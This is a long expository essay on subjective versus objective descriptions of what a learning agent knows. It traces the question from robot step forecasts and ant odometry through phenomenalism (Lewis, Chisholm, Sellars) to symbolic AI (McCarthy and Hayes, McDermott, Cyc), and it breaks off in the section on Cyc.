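# Subjective and objective descriptions of what a learning agent knows

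## Two ways to describe what an agent knows

A learning agent is a system that senses its surroundings, acts on them, and uses experience to get better at predicting or acting. Examples include a robot that learns its way around a building and a program that learns to play a video game. There are two ways to describe what such a system has learned. One is to say that the robot expects its bumper to make contact after twenty more steps forward, which refers only to what the robot senses and does. The other is to say that the robot knows the wall is two metres away, which refers to things a surveyor could check with a tape measure even if the robot were switched off.

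Switching between subjective and objective descriptions of what an agent knows is usually harmless. Sometimes it is a mistake, which is hard to notice because the agent's prediction is still accurate. When is an observer justified in reading a learned prediction as a statement about an objective quantity? Philosophers debated an earlier version of this question decades before anyone built a learning robot, and people who study trained neural networks debate a later one today.

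### The agent, its stream and its state

A learning agent is usually described in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. In the setup described in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$, and emits an action $a_t$. The environment responds with the next observation and reward, and the cycle repeats. The full ordered sequence of these inputs and outputs is the agent's sensorimotor stream, its only contact with the world.

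The environment state $s_t$ is the full condition of the world at time $t$, which the agent never sees directly. *Learning to track environment state via predictive autoencoding* (2021) models each observation as a projection of the environment state onto a space that is usually much smaller, so quite different states can produce the same observation. For example, two rooms with the same wallpaper can look identical to a robot's camera.

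The agent's body counts as part of the environment, though it is easy to place it on the agent's side of the boundary. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) draws that boundary around the agent's internal "brain" and leaves the body outside, with the rest of the physical world. The diameter of a robot's wheels is therefore part of the environment state, just as the carpet is, and the robot has no more direct access to one than to the other.

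Instead, the agent has an agent state, its own summary of its past, which it uses to predict and act. Storing the entire stream would need ever more memory, so *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) has the agent compute each new state from the previous state and the latest observation, $U_t = \pi(U_{t-1}, X_t)$, under a limit $I(H_t; U_t) \le c$. Here $H_t$ is the history of observations, $I$ measures how much information the state carries about that history, and $c$ is the agent's capacity, beyond which information is lost. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects this kind of limit with the "Big World Hypothesis" of Javed and Sutton, which holds that the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent and so appears to it as ever-changing. For example, a robot with no room in its state for floor coverings would experience a carpet as an unexplained change in how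 it rolls.

A subjective description of what an agent knows uses only the agent's own sensations, actions and time steps. An objective description uses publicly shared terms, such as metres, walls or the squares of a board, which do not depend on one agent's body or position. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes nearly the same distinction between "experiential" and "objective" terms in a set of lecture slides. In *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton applies the distinction to everyday knowledge. "The car is 10 meters ahead" seems to be about the world regardless of anyone's experience, while "It is a long walk to the city centre" sounds more like a prediction of what walking there would be like.

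"Subjective" here means "in the agent's own terms" and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) goes further. It describes an agent's uncertain inferences about its own needs as subjective, and argues on this basis that the agent could have subjective experiences. Describing a robot's predictions in terms of the steps it counts doesn't require accepting or rejecting that argument. These predictions are also not matters of opinion, because they can be wrong, as when the robot predicts contact after 20 steps and makes contact after 25.

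An objective description, as defined above, can be false. "The wall is three metres away" is an objective description even if the wall is two metres away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* records a different usage, in which an objective claim is one that describes the world correctly.

### Twenty steps to the wall

Suppose a robot faces a wall 2.0 m away and rolls 0.10 m with each forward step. After enough practice, it predicts that it will reach the wall in 20 steps. This prediction is a forecast, which is a learned estimate of how much of some signal the agent would collect if it behaved in a stated way. The technical name is general value function. Here the signal is 1 for every forward step, and the behaviour is to roll straight ahead until contact. Now suppose somebody lays a carpet on which the wheels slip, so that each step covers only 0.08 m, or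 leaves the floor bare and fits larger wheels, so that each step covers 0.20 m.

| Condition | Metres per step | Correct forecast at 2.0 m | Distance when the correct forecast is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare floor, original wheels | 0.10 | 20 steps | 2.0 m |
| Carpet, original wheels | 0.08 | 25 steps | 1.6 m |
| Bare floor, larger wheels | 0.20 | 10 steps | 4.0 m |

Three claims about the robot's prediction are easily confused. The most modest is that the prediction is accurate, which the robot can check for itself by rolling forward and counting steps to see whether it touches the wall when predicted. The second is that the prediction correlates with distance in the training conditions. On the bare floor, an experimenter would find a perfect correlation, because the correct prediction is always ten times the distance in metres. The most ambitious claim is that the prediction tracks distance,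 meaning that it varies with distance, and not with other things, over a stated range of conditions. This claim fails if the range includes carpet, where the prediction rises from 20 to 25 although the wall is no farther away.

A robot that had learned its job well would correctly forecast 25 steps on carpet. An observer who kept the bare-floor conversion would read this as 2.5 m, and after the change of wheels would read 1.0 m, half the true value, even though the robot had not learned poorly. A variable that stayed at 20 in all three rows of the table would track distance, but it would be wrong as a forecast of steps in two of them. No single number can both track distance and forecast steps in all three cases, and data from the bare floor cannot reveal which of these the robot's number does, because the two coincide there.

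Suppose a technician swaps the wheels overnight. In the morning the robot still predicts 20 steps, which is now a bad forecast, but the old conversion turns it into 2.0 m, which is the correct distance. The robot bumps into the wall after 10 steps and, over the next few trials, corrects its prediction to 10. The forecast is now accurate, but the old conversion turns it into 1.0 m, although the wall is still 2.0 m away.

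Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* are a real example. They wander far from the nest in search of food and return in a straight line by keeping track of the directions and distances they have walked. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, changed the length of the ants' legs to test whether they measure distance by counting strides. Ants that walked 10 m to a feeder on normal legs and returned on stilts made of pig bristle went about 15.3 m before they began to search for the nest. Ants whose legs were cut short at mid-shin for the return began to search at about 5.75 m. On later trips, when the same ants walked both ways on their altered legs, they again searched close to 10 m. The same logic applies to the ant's count of past strides as to the robot's forecast of future steps. The count worked for the ant as long as its body stayed the same in both directions, but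 anyone who read it as a distance in metres would have been wrong by about half once the legs were altered.

The ants also show why the definition of tracking mentions a range. Ronacher (2020), in *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, accepts the stride-counting explanation and reviews evidence that the ants' estimates hold up when they carry heavy loads, walk backwards, or even lose a leg or two. Over hills, the ants register the horizontal distance rather than the longer path they walked, with a precision that stays roughly constant up to slopes of 45° and breaks down at 60°. So the ant's internal quantity tracks horizontal distance across loads and moderate slopes, but fails to track it when an experimenter changes the length of the legs between the outward and homeward runs. We cannot use these experiments to determine whether the quantity "really" represents distance without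 specifying a range.

### The risky interpretation

Mark Ring's first example in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) is a forecast called "Steps to wall from here". In a footnote, he remarks that a reader may be tempted to take it for the agent's distance to the wall. He calls this "a risky interpretation" because nothing guarantees that much, or any, of what such an agent learns will correspond to an objective entity. Over-reading means ascribing to a learned variable an objective meaning that the evidence does not support.

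Later in the paper, Ring describes an imagined robot with a camera, two wheels and a finger that senses touch. He notes that the robot's estimate of the steps to the nearest obstacle would differ if it had different wheels, and would take account of thick carpet or slippery floors that the camera can detect. This sensitivity is useful in a forecast, but it means the estimate does not correspond to a fixed distance in metres.

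How well a forecast matches a distance depends on the behaviour it assumes, as well as on the floor and the robot's body. Ring defines two forecasts of "wall distance" for the same robot, one assuming that it acts at random until it arrives beside a wall and the other that it takes the quickest route it has learned. From the same spot, the two will generally give different numbers. The rule for stopping also affects the forecast. In another forecast, which Ring names "Distance to Wall", the robot rolls straight ahead but has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at every step before it arrives, which guarantees that the behaviour ends. The expected number of steps to a wall $n$ steps away is then $10(1 - 0.9^n)$. This is about 8.8 for a wall 20 steps away and about 9.9 for a wall 40 steps away, so doubling the distance raises the forecast by only 12 per cent. The forecast stays below 10 however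 far away the wall is. It still puts walls in the right order, so it is related to distance, but much less closely than its name suggests.

Ring knows that his names do this. He grants that the word "distance" comes readily to mind, and he warns that treating his robot's "Wall Right" forecast as an encoding of the concept of a wall obscures what the forecast estimates, which is how long the robot could roll forward while staying beside something it could turn to and touch, such as a long sofa. His evidence here is a thought experiment in which he assumes a perfect learner and builds every forecast by hand, so it cannot show how often observers misread real systems. The warning holds regardless, because the carpet arithmetic is enough to establish that an accurate forecast can differ from a measurement of distance.

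In his footnote, Ring also speculates that confusion between the two kinds of description may have produced some of the seemingly insoluble problems of AI, because researchers looked for objective definitions of things that are fundamentally subjective. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had described a general form of this error in a lecture available online from Tanner Lectures (2024). Nagel argued that stepping back from appearances often improves our understanding, because we and our appearances are parts of a larger reality. But people sometimes think this method has worked when it hasn't, and he calls the result a "false objectification". He was discussing ethics and metaphysics, and he was defending objectivity as much as limiting it.

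An experimenter can recover the distance in metres if the robot's agent state registers the kind of floor as well as the forecast. Multiplying the forecast of 25 steps by 0.08 m per step gives 2.0 m, even if no part of the robot computes that distance. Experimenters usually recover such quantities with a probe, a second model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. They train the probe against the ground truth, meaning the objective value, which the experimenter knows and the agent usually does not. A probe trained and tested only on bare floor has the difficulty already described, so researchers have had to devise harder tests.

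### What each description is good for

The argument for the subjective description is that the agent can check it. The robot that predicts 20 steps to the wall can roll forward and count, and each trial provides a correction without labelled data or a human judge. Sutton calls experience "free" data because the system generates it in ordinary operation for as long as it runs. The drawback, he acknowledges, is that experience is private and hard to communicate. A second robot with larger wheels, starting beside the first, might predict 10 steps. Both predictions are right, but neither robot can use the other's number without a conversion that neither has. "Two metres" is useful to both robots and to a person buying a cable to reach the wall. Sutton concedes that public terms are superior for everything humans do, with the possible exception of creating AI.

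An agent also cannot establish everything about its world by checking. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) separates an intrinsic view of the world from an extrinsic one. On the intrinsic view, two states of the world count as the same if every possible sequence of actions would give the agent the same probabilities of sensor readings. The extrinsic view also uses knowledge of how the world works, which the agent lacks. Suppose someone doubled the size of everything in the example: the room, the robot, its camera and the length of its step. The wall would now be 4.0 m away, but the camera image would be unchanged and the robot would still arrive in 20 steps. (A real motor would strain under the extra weight, so assume this robot has no sensor for that.) However far it rolled and counted, the robot could not tell which of the two worlds it was in, whereas people could, because they can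 hold a metre rule against the wall.

Another advantage of the objective description, which advocates of experience tend to overlook, is that it allows new forecasts to be worked out without new experience. Someone who knows that the wall is 2.0 m away and that the new wheels cover 0.20 m per step can calculate, before the robot moves, that it will reach the wall in 10 steps. A robot with only its old step forecast has to hit the wall and learn again. The distance stays fixed when the robot's body or the floor changes, and it explains why the forecasts change as they do.

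Sutton would reply that this too is knowledge of experience, in a convenient form. He argues that since we gain information about the world only through our sensors, and affect it only through our actions, "Everything we know about the world is a fact about our experience". Ring, whose paper began in 2010 as a collaboration with Sutton, proposes a similar hypothesis. Sutton's inference is doubtful, because what the robot learns through its camera and bumper may still be a fact about the wall.

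## Philosophers try to restate facts about objects as predictions of experience, 1928–1956

Between the late 1920s and the 1950s, some philosophers defended an earlier, stricter version of Sutton's claim. They argued that a statement about a physical object means no more than a set of statements about experience, and they tried to prove it by carrying out the translation. If they had succeeded, a fact about the wall would have been just a large enough set of predictions, so an observer could in principle have translated in either direction between a robot's predictions and facts about the wall.

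This view is called phenomenalism. Hirst (1967), in *Phenomenalism*, traces it to the belief that in perception we are directly aware only of private, passing sensations and never of objects. An obvious difficulty is that furniture stays in a room when everyone leaves, although nobody is there to have sensations of it. In the nineteenth century J. S. Mill filled these gaps with "permanent possibilities of sensation", but it was unclear what a merely possible sensation could be. Later phenomenalists avoided the question by translating sentences about objects into sentences about sensations. "There is a book on the table in the next room" becomes "If you were in the next room, you would have such-and-such sensations", perhaps of a red rectangular shape on a flat brown expanse. The advantage, as Quine (1969) explains in *Epistemology Naturalized*, is that whole sentences about bodies are translated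 into whole sentences about impressions, so nobody has to say which impressions a body is.

Rudolf Carnap made the first serious attempt to carry this out, in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), or "The Logical Structure of the World". W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) attacks the whole idea but admires Carnap's ingenuity. Starting from very little besides immediate experience and modern logic, Carnap defined a wide range of further sensory concepts. He got much less far with the physical world. He described a point in space and time by four numbers and planned to assign sensory qualities to such points. Quine objects that Carnap never said, in terms of experience, what it is for a quality to be *at* a point, which was exactly what he needed to translate.

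### Lewis's terminating judgments

The most careful version came from C. I. Lewis, a Harvard philosopher who had taught Quine, in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). Its basic unit is what Lewis called a terminating judgment, because acting on it ends in a definite experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* gives its form as

$$(S \wedge A) \rightarrow E$$

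or "given appearance $S$, if I do $A$, then $E$ will follow". For example, if I seem to see a sheet of paper, and I seem to pick it up and tear it, then I will seem to see or feel torn paper.

"Seem" has to be repeated because Lewis required all three parts to be in what he called expressive language, which conveys only how an experience seems to the person having it. Even the action has to be described as an experience of acting, because whether my hand really moved is a physical fact.

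Lewis used the arrow to say what *would* happen if the condition were met, based on a connection learned from past experience. This is stronger than "if $p$ then $q$" in elementary logic, which counts as true whenever $p$ is false. In that weaker sense, "If I open this drawer, I will see an elephant" would be true as long as I never opened the drawer. Lewis's kind of conditional can be true of a drawer that nobody ever opens, and he relied on this to deny that his theory made objects depend on minds.

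"There is a sheet of paper in front of me" is not itself a terminating judgment, since no finite series of tests could settle it beyond all doubt. Lewis held that it entails, and is entailed by, an indefinitely large set of conditionals, each with a qualification about probability:

$$(S \wedge A) \rightarrow (h)E$$

where $(h)$ means "in all probability". A few tests can still make the statement nearly certain. Suppose I begin undecided about the paper, and a test succeeds 95 per cent of the time if the paper is there and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. One success raises the probability from 50 to 95 per cent. A second, independent success raises it to about 99.7 per cent, a much smaller gain, and no number of successes takes it to 100.

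A robot's forecast has nearly the same form as a terminating judgment. $S$ is the camera image, $A$ is rolling forward, and $E$ is contact at the twentieth step. But Lewis went much further than this resemblance, claiming that the full meaning of "The wall is two metres away" is just a very long list of such conditionals.

### Chisholm's objection

Roderick Chisholm, a former student of Lewis's, attacked this claim in *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948). His argument relies on only one rule of logic. It can be illustrated with the statement "This is red", said of a ripe tomato, and the prediction "If I look at it, I will seem to see something red".

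1. If a statement entails a prediction, then the statement still entails it when we add any further statement consistent with the first. Extra premises cannot undo an entailment.
2. "The only light in the room is green" is consistent with "This is red".
3. When both are true, the prediction is false, because a red tomato looks nearly black in green light.
4. So the two statements together do not entail the prediction, and by the rule in step 1, "This is red" does not entail it on its own.

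The natural repair, predicting a red appearance only when the light and the observer are normal, leaves the translation into experience incomplete, because the composition of the light and the health of the observer's eyes are physical facts. Restating those facts as further predictions brings in more physical facts. For example, "The light is white" predicts that a sheet of paper will look white only if the paper is not blue and the observer's eyes are working properly.

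Lewis had anticipated part of this. He said that the conditions that matter must be among the appearances, so $S$ would include the look of daylight and the feeling of being clear-headed. That excludes the green lamp, because its light looks different from daylight. It doesn't exclude a lamp that mixes pure blue and pure yellow light, which can look white although it contains no red light for the tomato to reflect. However much of the scene $S$ includes, a critic can look for a physical condition that changes what follows without changing $S$.

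The robot facing the wall is a numerical example of Chisholm's objection. With the wall fixed at 2.0 m, the correct forecast still varied with the floor and the wheels, so "The wall is 2.0 m away" entails no particular number of steps.

The entailment also fails in the other direction. Hirst gives the example of a box covered and shaped to look and feel like a book. All the sensations so far match those of a book, but there is no book. Opening the box would reveal this, but Hirst doubts that every such test is part of what we *mean* by saying that there is a book. Similarly, the robot can make contact at the twentieth step when the wall is not 2.0 m away.

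### Lewis's reply

Lewis answered in the same issue of the journal, in *Professor Chisholm and Empiricism* (1948). He wrote that his kind of empiricism would be "altogether indefensible" if no statement of objective fact had consequences for experience without further premises about the conditions of perception.

His main answer was that Chisholm had overlooked the words "in all probability". The rule about extra premises does not hold for probabilities. Suppose a robot works in a building where 95 per cent of the floors are bare. Given a wall 2.0 m away, contact at step 20 has a probability of 0.95. Given the same wall and a carpet, the probability is close to zero, and both figures are correct.

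Lewis is right about the arithmetic, but the hedged conditional still doesn't follow from the statement about the object. He had claimed that it does, much as "It is coloured" follows from "It is red". If he were right, the conditional would be true whenever the statement about the object is true. But if the robot is moved to a building where only 30 per cent of the floors are bare, the wall is still 2.0 m away and "In all probability, contact at step 20" is false. The figure of 0.95 depended on the floors, which are physical objects that the statement about the wall doesn't cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that such probabilities seem to depend on an unstated assumption that material conditions are normal.

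Lewis could object that this example treats probability as a frequency in the world, whereas he took it to be a logical relation between a conclusion and a person's evidence. On his view, we should look at the robot's past trials, not at the building. His other, more promising defence looks at those trials case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this defence with someone with permanently numb fingers who reaches for a doorknob.

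If the person can feel the numbness, perhaps as tingling, it becomes part of the appearances, and a different conditional applies. If the numbness is recent and they can't feel it, they still have every reason to expect a hard, round feeling, because that has usually followed in the past. The expectation will be disappointed, but a probability allows for that. In the strangest case, the fingers have always been numb without the person feeling it, and they never learned to expect the hard, round feeling at all. A defender of Lewis can say that when this person thinks "There is a doorknob", their thought is not quite the same as ours.

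All three cases have counterparts in the robot example: a robot whose camera can see the carpet, one whose wheels were changed overnight, and one that has only ever worked on carpet that looks like bare floor. The reply describes well what each robot should expect. After the overnight change, 20 steps is the reasonable forecast given the evidence, although it is wrong.

Chisholm, however, was asking what follows from the wall's being 2.0 m away, not what it is reasonable to expect. On this defence, the answer depends on the robot's past experience. A robot that has always operated on carpet should expect 25 steps, while one from a bare floor should expect 20. Lewis accepted some of this, since he allowed that people can pick out the same object by different sensory tests. The concession is sensible, but it means that the object they share is not any one person's set of predictions.

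So the reply defends learning from experience, but not the translation of facts about objects into predictions of experience. Lewis had taken a better view earlier, in *Mind and the World Order* (1929), where he wrote that the physical conditions of perception belong in the "if" clause of these predictions. He later rejected that view.

### Beliefs meet experience together

Chisholm concluded that, unless we have a reason not to, we are entitled to trust our ordinary perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that we are seeing a doorknob, without first deriving them from sensations. Quine instead called it a dogma that each meaningful statement is equivalent to one built from terms for immediate experience. He held that we test statements about the world in groups, and wrote in 1969 that a single statement has "no fund of experiential implications" of its own.

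The prediction that the robot will hit the wall at step 20 follows only from the distance to the wall and the length of a step together. If contact comes at step 25 instead, at least one belief is false, but the collision doesn't show which. The wall could be 2.5 m away, each step could cover 0.08 m, or the counter could have added five steps that the robot never took. An engineer can keep any one of the original beliefs about the distance, the step length or the counter by changing another. Quine made the much bolder claim that even the laws of logic could in principle be revised in this way, but the robot example doesn't depend on it.

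Lewis answered this too, denying that we test our beliefs as one undivided block, because some are more probable than others before the test and more closely connected with the result. He was partly right. If a second wall that was once 40 steps away now takes 50 to reach, then either both walls have moved back by a quarter of their distance or one thing has changed about how the robot rolls. Almost anyone would conclude that the rolling had changed. But that judgment relies on other beliefs about the world, such as that walls seldom move, so Lewis's answer doesn't help someone who wants to translate "The wall is 2.0 m away" by itself.

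Chisholm's objection defeats the claim that a single statement about an object comes with its own list of predicted experiences, and so it removes any general justification for replacing "2.0 m" with "20 steps", or the reverse. It doesn't affect any terminating judgment. A robot can still learn one forecast for floors that look bare and another for floors that look carpeted, and it can revise thousands of such predictions together without ever stating a distance in metres. The modern hypothesis that all of an agent's knowledge is predictive is therefore compatible with the objection, provided its defenders don't also claim that each sentence about the world can be translated into predictions.

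Hirst also argues that even a complete set of predictions would leave patterns in experience unexplained. When my view of a table gives way to a view of the street, it is usually because I have turned my head, and someone else in the room can see the table the whole time. If the table goes on existing, that explains why the gaps in my experience match my own movements and why two people's experiences agree. Without it, Hirst argues, we have a long series of coincidences. A phenomenalist can answer that these regularities are all we meant by a lasting public object, but this answer describes the pattern accurately without explaining it.

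### Sellars on how things look

Hirst notes that phenomenalists also had trouble producing a language to translate statements about objects into. They could list a few colours and shapes, but these would not distinguish a book from a chocolate box, so they resorted to phrases like "a booklike sensation", which use the word they were supposed to explain. Most blamed this difficulty on the limits of ordinary language.

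Wilfrid Sellars raised a more basic objection in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that to recognise that something *looks* green, a person must already have the concept of *being* green, which involves knowing in what circumstances to view a thing to tell its colour. He imagined John, a young necktie seller who is new to electric light. John calls a tie green in the shop, but when a friend takes him outdoors, he sees that it is blue. After several such mistakes, John learns to say in the shop that the tie *looks* green. He is holding back from a claim about the tie's colour because the lighting is bad, rather than reporting a simpler kind of fact that he knew all along.

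If this is right, Lewis's expressive language cannot be the independent starting point that a translation needs, because nobody could understand "I seem to see something red" without already understanding something about red things and good light. Lewis had admitted that the vocabulary of expressive statements comes from talk about objects. He thought this was harmless because only the words are borrowed and they serve a different purpose, and because we need such statements only to discuss knowledge, not to have it. Sellars's story about John makes the first reason hard to believe, but the second is somewhat persuasive.

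McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, argues that Sellars was attacking traditional empiricism, which holds that experience yields knowledge that presupposes no other knowledge of the world, and not empiricism in general. The distinction matters for machines because a robot can learn to predict when a bumper signal will switch from 0 to 1 without understanding any words. The signal is not a report that something looks or feels a certain way. An engineer who labels it "contact with the wall" is using a concept of walls that came from somewhere other than the signal.

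## Symbolic AI writes knowledge as facts about the world, 1958–1991

The first researchers who tried to give a computer common sense could type in facts about the world. They didn't need to turn facts about walls into predictions of experience, which the phenomenalists had been unable to do. In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program called the Advice Taker. It would store sentences in a formal logical language and deduce from them what to do, so a person could improve its behaviour by telling it something instead of rewriting it. People now call this general approach symbolic AI. Logicism was the branch that relied most on deduction.

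McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, listed the approach's assumptions: the physical world exists, the senses supply information about it, and our common-sense view of it is roughly right. They proposed using everything people already know to construct a program that knows, rather than building up from bare experience. The people who supplied the facts would also test the program by comparing its beliefs with their own observations.

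### A block, a move and the situation afterwards

McCarthy and Hayes's notation is the situation calculus. A situation $s$ is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe a situation completely, so a program holds only some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. The expression $result(p, a, s)$ stands for the situation that follows when $p$ carries out action $a$ in situation $s$.

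Suppose a robot $R$ faces a table with three blocks on it, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and call this situation $s_0$. Each block is on the table and each is clear, meaning that nothing rests on it. A rule for moving blocks might be

$$clear(x,s) \wedge clear(y,s) \wedge x \neq y \rightarrow on(x,y,result(R, move(x,y), s))$$

or "if two different blocks are clear, then after $R$ moves one onto the other, it is on the other". Let $s_1$ be the situation after $R$ moves $A$ onto $B$. Putting $A$ and $B$ into the rule gives $on(A,B,s_1)$, and the program can deduce this before the robot moves at all. The rule doesn't mention a camera, a gripper or a number of steps, so a robot with a different body could use it unchanged.

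Block $C$ is obviously still on the table in $s_1$, but this doesn't follow from anything above, because the rule covers only what a move changes. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this when they tried to prove that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed because no premise guaranteed that the caller would still have a telephone after opening the directory. They could fill each gap by adding a sentence, but $n$ actions and $m$ fluents might need $mn$ of them. With 20 actions and 100 fluents, that is up to 2,000 sentences, most of them stating that some action doesn't change some fluent. They called this the frame problem.

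A critic could also invent endless exceptions to the telephone example. The page might be torn out, the caller might be blind, or the phone system might be down. Chisholm had objected to Lewis in the same way, adding a green lamp to spoil a prediction about a red tomato. McCarthy and Hayes were predicting a telephone call rather than a sensation, but exceptions spoiled their prediction just as easily. They suggested that the program deduce only what would *normally* happen, unless it held a sentence to the contrary, and warned that the idea might prove useless.

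### What a description has to be adequate for

McCarthy and Hayes distinguished three kinds of adequacy for representations. A representation is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts. One example is a representation of the world as a collection of particles with forces between them. A representation is epistemologically adequate for a person or machine that can use it in practice to express the facts it actually has. The particle representation is not epistemologically adequate, because nobody can use it to express the fact that John is at home. Heuristic adequacy, which they proposed tentatively, requires that the language also be able to express the reasoning that solves a problem.

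McCarthy and Hayes used this distinction against an early version of the view that intelligence is prediction. Several researchers had written programs to continue a sequence of symbols from its past, on the theory that a person's experience is also a sequence. McCarthy and Hayes granted that the theory was metaphysically adequate, but denied that people's knowledge takes this form. In their example, a spectator who correctly predicts the course of a football game predicts that one team is tiring and will start to fumble, not each flicker of light and shadow.

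This is a good argument against predicting every input exactly. It is weaker against forecasts, which leave out such moment-to-moment detail, and Ring considers one-step predictions too precise to be generally useful. But someone who wants to express all knowledge as forecasts still has to explain how to express "the team is tiring" that way, and Ring's worked examples cover only walls, rooms and floor plans. McCarthy and Hayes, for their part, conceded that ordinary language is not adequate to express what people know about how to recognise a particular face.

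McCarthy and Hayes also asked when an outsider may say that a machine believes something. Suppose a rule assigns beliefs to each internal state of the machine. They pointed out that it is easy to construct a rule that ascribes any single belief. When the robot facing the wall forecasts 20 steps, one observer can stipulate that it believes "The wall is 2.0 m away", and another can stipulate "1.6 m". It would be remarkable, though, if under one rule the robot's beliefs were consistent and correct, new beliefs followed from old ones, observation produced true beliefs, and the robot acted on its beliefs. So they held that we have to validate the whole system of ascribed beliefs, and that a single ascription has no meaning apart from it. The "2.0 m" rule does badly by this standard on carpet, where it assigns a false belief to a robot that forecasts accurately.

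### Naive physics and Cyc

In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed writing down all of everyday physics in a formal language. According to the online introduction *Naive Physics*, the aim was to describe the world as most people think about it, not as physicists do. Hayes grouped the work into clusters of closely connected concepts, such as liquids, support, and inside and outside. He wanted many facts for each concept, because otherwise the axioms would not determine what their terms meant. He put off writing any program to use the facts, since a program can appear to work even when its representation of the world is wrong. The committee that was supposed to share out the clusters never met.

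The staff of Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in Texas in 1984, wrote down many more facts. They entered by hand the kind of knowledge that an encyclopedia leaves out because readers already have it, such as the fact that people who have died stay dead. Lenat hoped that a program with enough of this background could learn the rest by reading.

A shared vocabulary appealed to these researchers partly because it made knowledge easy to correct. A person can read the sentence "Block $C$ is on the table", see that it is false, and delete it. Facts written down once can also be reused. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a single solution to the problem of what information is available, and what follows from it, could support many different methods of search. One new sentence can also change many conclusions. A planner that learns the door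 of Room 5 is locked can drop every route through that door at once. McCarthy and Hayes contrasted this with experiments in which random changes to machine code were supposed to produce intelligent programs. Learning a new fact does not correspond to any small change in such code.

However, a vocabulary is shared only to the extent that people use it the same way. Sutton (2001) reported that projects like Cyc had great trouble getting contributors to choose the same categories and mean the same things by them, and that more cases seemed to fall outside the categories than inside them.

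### What a name adds

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott criticized programmers in his own symbolic tradition who name the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he wrote that such a programmer is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead himself most of all. He advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

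*Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples. A program contains a token HAPPINESS, joined by an IS-A link to a token STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second token G1073, the program contains IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought "looks much more dubious". If we rename the other tokens too, only an arbitrary relation between two arbitrary tokens remains.

The rule about blocks can take the same test. Write $G_1$ for *clear*, $G_2$ for *on*, $G_3$ for *move* and $G_4$ for *result*:

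$$G_1(x,s) \wedge G_1(y,s) \wedge x \neq y \rightarrow G_2(x,y,G_4(R,G_3(x,y),s))$$

The computer now derives $G_2(A,B,s_1)$ just as it derived $on(A,B,s_1)$ before. Renaming removes nothing from the program, so the reader had supplied whatever now seems missing. The renamed rule is also true of things other than blocks. For example, $A$, $B$ and $C$ could be three people at a ticket counter, each with nobody behind them. $G_2(x,y)$ could mean "$x$ stands directly behind $y$", and $G_3(x,y)$ could be the action of sending $x$ to stand behind $y$. The same derivation then shows that $A$ ends up behind $B$ in a queue.

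A logicist can reply by adding axioms. For example, an axiom saying that a block moves with the block it rests on rules out the queue, where a person need not follow the person in front. McCarthy gave roughly this reply in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), a set of comments on a later paper by McDermott. He accepted ordinary words as reminders, provided nobody later tries to "sneak the extra connotations back in" without changing the axioms. Under this sensible rule, a designer may call the relation "on", but may not conclude that $A$ will fall when someone pulls $B$ away until an axiom supports that conclusion.

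We can apply McDermott's test to Ring's "Distance to Wall" forecast by renaming it G0034. The robot can still check the forecast, whereas a renamed HAPPINESS gives it nothing to check. But the new name does not suggest metres, as the old one did.

### Writing down the facts before the program

McDermott had helped with the effort to write common sense in logic, but he broke with it in *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987). He traced the effort back to McCarthy's work and Hayes's manifesto, and argued that it depended on the unspoken premise that a large part of thinking is deduction. If that premise is false, it is hard to say what follows from a body of facts without also saying how a program will use them, which makes Hayes's plan to postpone writing the program much less attractive.

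McCarthy agreed that working out what caused a soda cup to be empty, one of McDermott's examples, takes more than deduction. But he insisted that deduction is essential to it, and that logic was "the only game in town". He also thought that within a model of a situation, a planner does something very like proving that a plan will work, but that deciding that the model corresponds well enough to the world takes other kinds of reasoning as well. This matters for reading objective meanings into a machine, because the deduction about $A$ and $B$ is valid whether or not there are any blocks on the table, and further deduction from the same sentences cannot reveal whether there are.

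Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with McDermott about deduction but thought him too pessimistic. He argued that designers could still write down an agent's beliefs, preferences and plans before programming it, even if the agent then reasoned by weighing which conclusions were worth drawing. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, was more critical of the logicists. He credited them with stressing the content and vocabulary of intelligent systems, but thought their hope of describing knowledge independently of its use had distracted them from that work. These critics were disputing how a program should use its facts, and none of them recommended that machines describe the world in terms of sensations.

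### The electric encyclopedia

In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge" (1991), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defended the strategy behind Cyc. They argued that a system performs at a high level mainly because of its specific knowledge, and that in unexpected situations it must fall back on more general knowledge and on analogies. On this view, AI most needed a very large body of explicit knowledge.

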